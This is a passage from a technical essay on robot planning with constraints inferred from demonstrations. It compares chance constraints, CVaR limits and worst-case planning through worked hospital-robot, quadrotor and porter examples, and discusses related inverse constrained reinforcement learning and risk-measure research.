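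In one test, a simulated quadrotor carries a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The weight limits how hard the quadrotor may accelerate. A single demonstration shows that a squared control effort of 97.85 is safe, but values between that and 100 remain uncertain. No plan can satisfy every constraint that remains possible within the 30 time steps available, so the planner minimises the probability of violation. The resulting plan takes the quadrotor over every possible obstacle, with some risk of exceeding the effort limit. If the sensors detect a violation, the quadrotor updates its posterior and switches to another plan.

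| Method | Average number of violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the probability of violation | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Sample constraints and enforce them until no plan exists | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Avoid only what is certainly unsafe | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The test constraints came from the posterior. The sampling method does worse because the order of the draws determines which constraints it enforces, whereas the other planner chooses which ones to drop. The fixed scenario subset in Go and colleagues' chance constraint has the same weakness, which more than doubled the number of violations here.

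The results report how many violations occurred but not how severe they were. In this problem, the effort can exceed the true limit by about 2% at most, while a collision could destroy the quadrotor. A planner that minimises the probability of violation would have risked a collision instead of excess effort if the collision had been slightly less probable. A planner using CVaR could have distinguished the two violations, but only if each had been assigned a loss, which the demonstrations do not provide.

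Another test shows how much extra control effort it can take to satisfy every hypothesis. A quadrotor flies through a maze after five demonstrations that reveal obstacles but not their sizes, leaving 30 unknown parameters. Its planner minimises control effort divided by the probability that the plan is safe, so a plan with an effort of 1 and a 50% chance of being safe scores the same as a certainly safe plan with an effort of 2. The planner also keeps the option of stopping or turning before any obstacle its sensors might reveal. Chou and colleagues report an average effort of 1.28 for this planner, against 6.29 for one that avoids every possible obstacle. An optimistic planner that explores as it goes needed 5.51 because it often flew into a likely dead end.

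For the hospital robot, the limit that satisfies every hypothesis is almost the same as the CVaR limit (6.5 against 6.67). In the maze, satisfying every hypothesis multiplied the effort by about five. The difference comes from the number of hypotheses. With three, the worst 5% already contains the worst case, but when thousands of obstacle shapes are possible, a plan that avoids all of them may have to take a very long detour.

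### More demonstrations

The criteria disagree because the posterior is spread out, so they should agree more as evidence accumulates. Suppose that the hospital has no special rule and that each further period of watching the staff doubles the odds of θ₁ against both other hypotheses. The best rewards change as follows:

| Odds of θ₁ multiplied by | Probability of θ₃ | Chance constraint (5%) | Mean cost | CVaR (95%) | Every hypothesis |
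|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 | 9.51 | 6.67 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10 | 10 | 6.81 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 10 | 10 | 8.04 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0.41% | 10 | 10 | 8.36 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 0.21% | 10 | 10 | 9.01 | 6.5 |
| 32 | 0.10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |

Under the CVaR limit, the planner does not take route A until the odds have grown 32-fold. In the earlier example of the porter with the cart, two observations would have been enough. A planner that must satisfy every hypothesis never changes its policy, because the probability of θ₃ never reaches zero.

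If θ₃ is true instead, the evidence raises its probability. After its odds have doubled once, θ₃ has a probability of 5.8%, and both the chance constraint and the CVaR limit select the half-and-half mixture of B and C, which is the best policy under the true rule. The chance-constrained robot switches to this mixture abruptly, having entered the sterile area on every run until then. The planner that limits the mean cost is slower. Its policy still has a cost of 15.6 under the true rule after one doubling, and the cost takes five doublings to fall to 1.9.

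With a finite set of hypotheses, every observation multiplies the odds, so the wrong ones quickly become improbable. Uncertainty about a continuous quantity shrinks more slowly. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate for an agent that does not know its transition probabilities and applies CVaR to the posterior at every step. For a fixed policy, the gap between the value this agent computes and the policy's true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions, so halving the gap takes four times as much data.

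At each state, the caution lowers the computed value on average by

γ × 2.063 × σ / √N at the 95% level,

where σ² is the variance of the value of the next state, divided by the share of the data that comes from the current state. The factor 2.063 is the CVaR multiplier for a normal distribution, since the posterior becomes normal as data accumulate. (A later formula in the paper prints the gap with the opposite sign, but the theorem and the discussion agree that caution lowers the value.) The computed value also varies around this average with a standard deviation of γσ/√N, because the data themselves are random. Counting one state's contribution only, the agent is therefore too optimistic about 2% of the time.

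Since the agent applies CVaR at every step, these gaps add up to as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the gap for one step. Wang and Zhou checked the theorem on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player slips on ice and can fall into holes. Over 500 repetitions with between 10,000 and a million transitions, the distribution of the scaled gap approached the predicted normal curve.

Inferred costs follow the same 1/√N rate if more demonstrations make their posterior normal and narrow. Nothing builds up over time in this case, because one hypothesis applies to the whole run. Suppose a policy's hypothesis cost has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 4/√N after N demonstrations, and the budget is 1. The mean limit accepts the policy at once. The 5% chance constraint accepts it when 1.645 × 4/√N falls to 0.2, the gap between the mean and the budget, which happens at about 1,080 demonstrations. The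 CVaR limit accepts it when 2.063 × 4/√N falls to 0.2, at about 1,700. With a normal posterior, CVaR at the 5% level needs about 57% more demonstrations than the chance constraint to accept the same policy, for any mean below the budget.

Caution has a further drawback for an agent that learns while it acts, because the agent avoids the actions it knows least about. Wang and Zhou compared several CVaR levels with Thompson sampling, a standard method that samples one hypothesis and acts as if it were true, in a test with ten options whose rewards depend on the situation. At levels of 50% and 80%, the cautious agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling. At 90%, it lost the least until about round 50,000 but the most by round 200,000.

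In Frozen Lake, the best level depended on how hard it was to climb out of a hole. Of the four levels tested, 99% worked best when an attempt to climb out succeeded 10% of the time, and 80% worked best when it succeeded 60% or 80% of the time. The algorithm samples only as many hypotheses as it needs to put one in the tail, such as ten at the 90% level, so in effect it plans for the worst hypothesis in a small sample. Planning at 99% took about eight times as long as at 90%.

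Wang and Zhou's theorem assumes that every state the policy visits supplies a fixed share of the data. Demonstrations of a constraint often don't meet this condition, because good demonstrators stay out of forbidden places and have no reason to visit many of the permitted ones. Avoiding a place is evidence of a rule only if going there would have helped the demonstrator. If θ₁ and θ₃ predict the same behaviour from the staff on every delivery, watching more deliveries leaves the odds between them at thirty to one, and the four limits each still select a different policy.

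## Whether inferred costs can say how bad a violation is

Watching more deliveries may also fail to show how serious a violation would be. The robot's planner uses a cost of 40 for route A under θ₃, and the example simply supplied that number. CVaR depends on such numbers, and there is a good argument that demonstrations can't provide them:

1. CVaR averages costs across hypotheses, so the planner needs to know how a cost under one rule compares with a cost under another.
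2. When people obey a hard rule, their behaviour shows what the rule allows. It contains no breaches, so it doesn't show how bad a breach would be.
3. Multiplying a hypothesis's cost and budget by the same positive number leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged. Demonstrators who maximise reward within the limit would behave the same way in both versions.
4. The policy that a CVaR limit selects therefore depends on a unit that no evidence determines.

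### One rule in several units

Under θ₃, the robot's rule is 40u_A + 2u_B ≤ 1. Dividing the cost and the budget by 10 gives 4u_A + 0.2u_B ≤ 0.1, which allows exactly the same policies. The budgets now differ between hypotheses, so the planner limits the CVaR of the excess cost to 0. The worst 5% still consists of θ₃ and part of θ₂, and the limit is

0.6(4u_A + 0.2u_B − 0.1) + 0.4(u_A + 1.5u_B − 1) = 2.8u_A + 0.72u_B − 0.46 ≤ 0.

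The best policy now uses route B on 0.46/0.72 = 63.9% of runs, up from 55.6%. Other units give other policies:

| θ₃'s cost and budget multiplied by | Policy under the CVaR limit | Reward | Cost under θ₃ in the original unit (budget 1) | Policy under the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% B, 49.2% C | 6.52 | 1.02 | A always |
| 1 | 55.6% B, 44.4% C | 6.67 | 1.11 | A always |
| 1/10 | 63.9% B, 36.1% C | 6.92 | 1.28 | A always |
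| 1/100 | 63.4% A, 36.6% C | 8.17 | 25.4 | A always |

In the last row, an overrun of 24.4 in the sterile area enters the planner's calculation as 0.244. θ₂ makes up the rest of the tail, and its unused budget cancels the overrun. The chance constraint compares each hypothesis's cost with that hypothesis's own budget, so the unit doesn't affect its policy, but that policy sends the robot into the sterile area on every run.

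A hard constraint sets a budget of zero. If costs are never negative, a policy then meets the CVaR limit only if it has no cost under any hypothesis, whatever the CVaR level or the unit of cost. A designer who wants something less strict has to set a positive budget, and the meaning of that budget depends on the unit of the inferred cost.

### What demonstrations reveal about size

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the cost functions that fit an expert's behaviour, and their result supports the argument. They assume a known reward and either a hard constraint or an expert who never randomises. If the expert avoids an action that would bring more reward, taking it must lead to a higher expected cumulative cost than following the expert. The two costs must be equal if the expert takes the action, and the action's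 cost must be no higher if the expert avoids it and it would not bring more reward. These conditions constrain the signs of the cost differences but not their sizes.

For a forbidden action under a hard constraint, their explicit formula reduces to

cost = ζ × reward advantage,

where the reward advantage is how much more reward the action brings than the expert's behaviour, and ζ is a multiplier. In the porter example, the corridor earns 2 and the way around earns 1, so a porter who always goes around gives the corridor a cost of ζ × 1. The only upper limit on ζ comes from a maximum cost that Yue and colleagues assume in advance. If the maximum is 10, the corridor costs at most 10, and if it is 100, the corridor costs at most 100.

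Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite problem, in which the costs are known and the reward is not. Under standard conditions that make the best policy unique, they prove that solving the constrained problem is equivalent to solving an unconstrained one with the reward

r − ξc,

where ξ is the price of the constraint. Doubling the cost and the budget halves ξ, so the product ξc stays the same, and so does the behaviour. Without constraints, and with a bonus for randomness, an observer can recover the reward up to a family of changes that never affect the best policy. They show that this can fail once safety constraints apply.

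Some methods infer which situations are unsafe but not how bad each violation is. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) recovers a set of unsafe situations from demonstrations that satisfy every constraint and come within a fixed factor of the best possible performance. Given probabilities over such sets, a planner could apply a chance constraint directly, but a designer would have to add costs before the planner could use CVaR.

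BICRL does not fully avoid the problem, even though its penalty λ is in the same unit as the known reward. Suppose the porter avoids the corridor on all 100 trips. The model gives this record a probability of about 3 in a million if the penalty is 3, 98.8% if it is 10, and practically 100% if it is 40. The record is therefore strong evidence against small penalties but almost no evidence for choosing between 10 and 40.

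The porter's behaviour determines the lower end of the posterior for λ, but the designer's choice of prior determines the upper end, which matters most for CVaR. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 50, the posterior is roughly uniform from 6 to 50, with a mean of 28. If the prior extends to 100, the mean is 53.

A porter who occasionally breaks the rule reveals more about the penalty. If he goes through the corridor on one trip in 1,000, the most likely penalty is 7.9. This estimate depends on how rational the model assumes he is. If the designer multiplies the Q-values by 5, as some Bayesian methods do, the same record implies a penalty of only 2.4.

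### Ways to put costs on one scale

The simplest fix is to divide each hypothesis's cost by its own budget and limit the CVaR of the ratio to 1. The unit cancels, so the robot takes route B on 55.6% of runs for every row of the table. With a soft constraint, demonstrations can also reveal the ratio. Yue and colleagues prove that if some action would bring more reward than the expert's own, the expert must have used up the budget, so the budget equals the expert's expected cost. The ratio is then the robot's cost as a multiple of the staff's.

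Dividing each cost by its budget assumes that exceeding any budget by the same factor is equally bad. Suppose a hospital tolerates ten noisy trips through a ward and one delivery past an isolation room each night. The planner would treat twenty noisy trips and two such deliveries as equally serious. This division is impossible for a hard constraint, because its budget is zero.

Another repair is to give every cost function the same maximum, which a neural network that outputs costs between 0 and 1 does automatically. This assumes that the worst breach of each rule is equally bad. For the robot, a full breach of the rule about patient areas would count as much as a full breach of the rule about the sterile area. Scaling θ₂ and θ₃ so that the highest cost of any route under each is 1 gives a plan that takes route B 65.5% of the time and has a reward of 6.97.

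Capping high costs without rescaling the others does less damage if the cap is high enough. Route A earns 5 more than route C and adds 0.4 + 0.6x to CVaR, where x is its cost under θ₃. Route B earns 3 more than C and adds 1.8. The planner prefers B whenever x is above 4.33, so x doesn't have to be exactly 40. But with a cap of 4, the robot takes route A on 36% of its runs, and its average true cost under θ₃ is 14.3. The cap also has to apply to each step, because capping the total makes the limit nonconvex and the linear program no longer works.

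A hospital could also ask its staff how serious each violation would be. Rough answers may be enough, since any severity above 4.33 for route A leads to the same policy. But staff would have to compare breaches of different rules, such as noise and infection, and judge breaches of rules that may not exist. If staff are available, the designer could instead ask them whether the sterile area is off limits. Asking about severity makes more sense when one answer applies to many places. A judgement that infection is much worse than noise holds in every ward, but the robot may still have to infer which rules apply in each.

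### Preferences that grade violations

People can also compare examples of good and bad behaviour. Papadimitriou and Brown start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that someone prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))),

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties, and β expresses how consistent the person is. This has the same weakness as the porter's record. With β = 1, a gap of 10 already makes the preference almost certain, so a gap of 100 fits the choice no better. Rankings reveal the order of the trajectories but little about the distances between them.

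The remedy is to subtract a margin from the preferred trajectory's reward before comparing it with the other trajectory's reward. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and states roughly how the gaps between groups compare. The algorithm tries several sets of margins and keeps the set whose inferred rewards best match those statements.

In one simulated test, a point moves towards a goal past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red region with a penalty of 100. There were 60 demonstrations in each of three groups. Without margins, the method identified both regions as constraints but did not capture how bad the red one was. After the expert stated that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, the inferred penalties improved significantly. Papadimitriou and Brown repeated the test with a robot arm and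 penalties of 20 and 100, this time with a statement that the two gaps were about equal. The results of both tests are averages over five seeds.

They also compared their method with the one in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) on finding a boundary for two simulated walking robots. Their squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, against 70 and 103 for the other method, and their method took about a sixth of the time. However, their method had 100 examples labelled as bad, which the other did not, and the comparison measured errors in the boundary's location, not in the size of the penalty.

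The grading results are the most direct evidence that feedback can convey severity, but they rely on a known reward to set the unit. The statements about the gaps came from the true simulated rewards, so the tests do not show how well people can make such judgements. The method also needs examples of bad and very bad behaviour, so a hospital would have to simulate or describe an entry to the sterile area instead of demonstrating one. Because the model averages reward over each trajectory, the same breach counts ten times as much in a 10-step run as in a 100-step run.

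The margins alone also don't determine the size of a penalty. If only the very bad group enters the red region, increasing the red penalty never makes the rankings less probable, whatever the margin. The stated ratio stops the estimate from growing. Papadimitriou and Brown report the most probable penalties and leave planning with the full posterior to future work, so nobody has yet tested these graded costs in a CVaR limit.

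### When a chance constraint is the better choice

If a planner treats the unit as one more unknown and requires the CVaR limit to hold in every possible unit, it has to satisfy every hypothesis. This is because any overrun, however small, breaks the limit when the unit is large enough. CVaR then loses its advantage over worst-case planning.

A chance constraint is therefore the better choice when the evidence consists only of people obeying a rule and nobody can say how breaches of different rules compare. It also suits yes-or-no events, for which Majumdar and Pavone accept it. It ignores severity, but a designer who can rank the rules can reduce this problem without specifying costs by setting a different ε for each category. For example, the robot might accept a 5% probability of breaking an ordinary rule but only 1% for a rule about infection. Under those limits it can ignore neither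 θ₂ nor θ₃, so it splits its runs equally between B and C.

### Small changes to the posterior

Even with agreed costs, the posterior probabilities may be wrong. The two criteria respond to errors quite differently:

| Change | Policy under the CVaR limit | Reward under the CVaR limit | Reward under the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% B, 44.4% C | 6.67 | 10 |
| One percentage point moves from θ₃ to θ₁ | 58.8% B, 41.2% C | 6.76 | 10 |
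| θ₃ rises to 6% at the expense of θ₁ | 50% B, 50% C | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Route B costs 20 under θ₃ instead of 2 | 7.9% B, 92.1% C | 5.24 | 10 |
| Route A costs 4,000 under θ₃ instead of 40 | 55.6% B, 44.4% C | 6.67 | 10 |

The CVaR policy changes gradually with the probabilities but strongly with the cost of the route it uses. Of these changes, only the one that raises the probability of θ₃ above 5% affects the chance-constrained policy, and it cuts the reward by more than a third.

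Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, studied this contrast in finance, using a bank's 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio with a 99% VaR of $8.9 million and a 99% CVaR of $9.3 million. Adding one large loss had a limited effect on VaR, but its effect on CVaR grew in proportion to the loss. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of losses, such as moving a little probability to an extreme value, can change the estimate only slightly. Sample VaR is robust wherever the quantile is unique, but when losses can be arbitrarily large, neither sample CVaR nor any other coherent measure in the family they consider is robust. They conclude that subadditivity and robustness conflict.

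For a policy's hypothesis cost, their sensitivity formula says that a small extra probability η on a hypothesis with cost c, above VaR, raises CVaR by about

η × [(c − VaR)/(1 − α) + VaR − CVaR].

Adding a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% and a cost of 4,000 raises route A's CVaR from 24.4 to 104.4, while its VaR stays at 1. VaR fails where the quantile is not unique. For route A, this happens when θ₃ has a probability of exactly 5%, because any value from 1 to 40 then divides the worst 5% from the rest. The chance-constrained reward drops at the same probability.

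The conflict is milder for bounded costs. If no hypothesis cost exceeds 40, moving one percentage point of probability changes the 95% CVaR by at most 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8. Bounding costs therefore limits the effect of a bad posterior, but choosing the bound requires a judgement about severity.

Cont and colleagues suggest a compromise that averages VaR over a range of levels and leaves out the extreme tail. Dropping the worst 1% and averaging the next 4% gives route A a risk of 20.5, and the added hypothesis with a cost of 4,000 raises this only to 21.4. But the measure is not coherent, and it ignores any rule with a probability below 1%, however serious. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) argues that robust risk measures always produce pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". Route A under the chance constraint looks similar, since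 it earns the highest reward and the constraint ignores its worst outcome.

### Errors from the prior and the demonstrator model

*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) distinguishes model risk, which concerns an assumed reference distribution, from the problem Cont and colleagues study, where the distribution is estimated from data. A planner with inferred constraints faces both problems. Drawing more samples from the posterior reduces sampling error but does not correct any errors in its prior or demonstrator model.

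The prior matters most where demonstrations are uninformative. If it gives every pattern of marks equal probability, each state has a 50% chance of being forbidden. A state that the staff never had a reason to enter stays at 50% no matter how long the robot watches, and both criteria treat it as forbidden. If the prior had given each state a 2% chance, a 5% chance constraint could allow the robot to enter the state, while the 95% CVaR would include 40% of its cost.

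The assumed rationality of the demonstrators affects every hypothesis. In the porter example, a larger rationality constant gave a single observation thousands of times more weight. If a planner overstates rationality, a single mistake becomes near proof that no rule exists, and the probability of θ₃ may fall far below what CVaR needs to protect the sterile area. Changing the level α doesn't reliably correct this, because the error grows with each observation.

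### Planning for several posteriors

A designer who can't choose between priors can plan for all of them. Zhu and Fukushima (2009), in *Worst-Case Conditional Value-at-Risk with Application to Robust Portfolio Management*, introduced a measure that takes the highest CVaR over a set of distributions:

worst-case CVaR = max over p in the set of CVaR_α(C; p).

It is coherent. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection under Distributional Uncertainty*, give linear programs for a finite set of distributions, such as the forecasts of several experts. For inferred constraints, each posterior has its own threshold σ, its own excess variables and its own budget line, while all of them share the occupancy measure. (They add that distributions over the same scenarios can share one set of excesses. That is exact only if the thresholds are also equal. Otherwise sharing gives a stricter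 limit, which also covers every mixture of the distributions.)

Suppose three priors lead to probabilities of 2%, 3% and 6% for θ₃, with 7% for θ₂ in each case. Route B then has a CVaR of 1.7, 1.8 and 2, respectively. The third prior, the most pessimistic, determines the policy by itself, so the robot takes B on half of its runs, just as if it had to satisfy every hypothesis.

Huang and colleagues criticise worst-case methods for being too conservative when the extreme case is unlikely. For each distribution, they propose subtracting the lowest CVaR any decision could achieve from the CVaR of the decision being assessed. Like baseline regret, this would remove the cost of a forbidden door that every delivery must use. It doesn't change the robot's results, because route C has a CVaR of 0 under all three posteriors. The adjusted measure is also no longer coherent.

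Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to keep one posterior and apply a coherent risk measure such as CVaR to it, partly because they think worst-case methods are often too conservative. They prove that their posterior over transition probabilities converges to the truth. This may not hold for a posterior over constraints.

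### A true rule outside the hypothesis set

Worst-case CVaR still covers only the hypotheses on the list, as do a chance constraint and a requirement to satisfy every hypothesis on it.

The more cautious policy may even do more harm. Suppose the true rule, which is missing from the listed hypotheses, keeps route C free for the emergency team, and using C has a cost of 30. The CVaR policy uses C on 44.4% of its runs, so its expected cost is 13.3. The policy that satisfies every listed hypothesis has an expected cost of 15, and the chance-constrained policy, which always takes A, has none. The more cautious policies use C because it looks safe under the listed hypotheses, which omit the true rule.

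When no reward in the permitted class explains the expert, the inference method may give no warning. The method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse returns the reward under which the expert is closest to optimal. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* raises a similar concern that, if the expert is imperfect, its method will probably learn different constraints under which the expert's mistakes would be optimal.

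A posterior can put almost all its probability on a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the porter's corridor closes during visiting hours, but the only hypotheses are "no rule" and "always forbidden, with a penalty of 3". If the porter uses the corridor on 50 of 100 trips, the posterior favours "no rule" by about 40 trillion to one. No reasonable level of CVaR would then protect the patients during visiting hours.

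To catch this error, the designer should compare the demonstrations with what the best hypothesis predicts. With no rule, the model predicts that the porter will use the corridor on about 73 trips, give or take 4, so 50 is far outside its range. The posterior alone doesn't show this poor fit, because computing it involves dividing by the total.

The check doesn't work for places that the staff have no reason to visit, since a missing rule there doesn't affect their behaviour. A designer can add a catch-all hypothesis that forbids anything the staff have not done. If its probability is above 5%, a chance constraint restricts the robot to what the staff have done. Under a CVaR limit, even a 1% probability has an effect, but the size of that effect depends on a cost that the designer has to make up.
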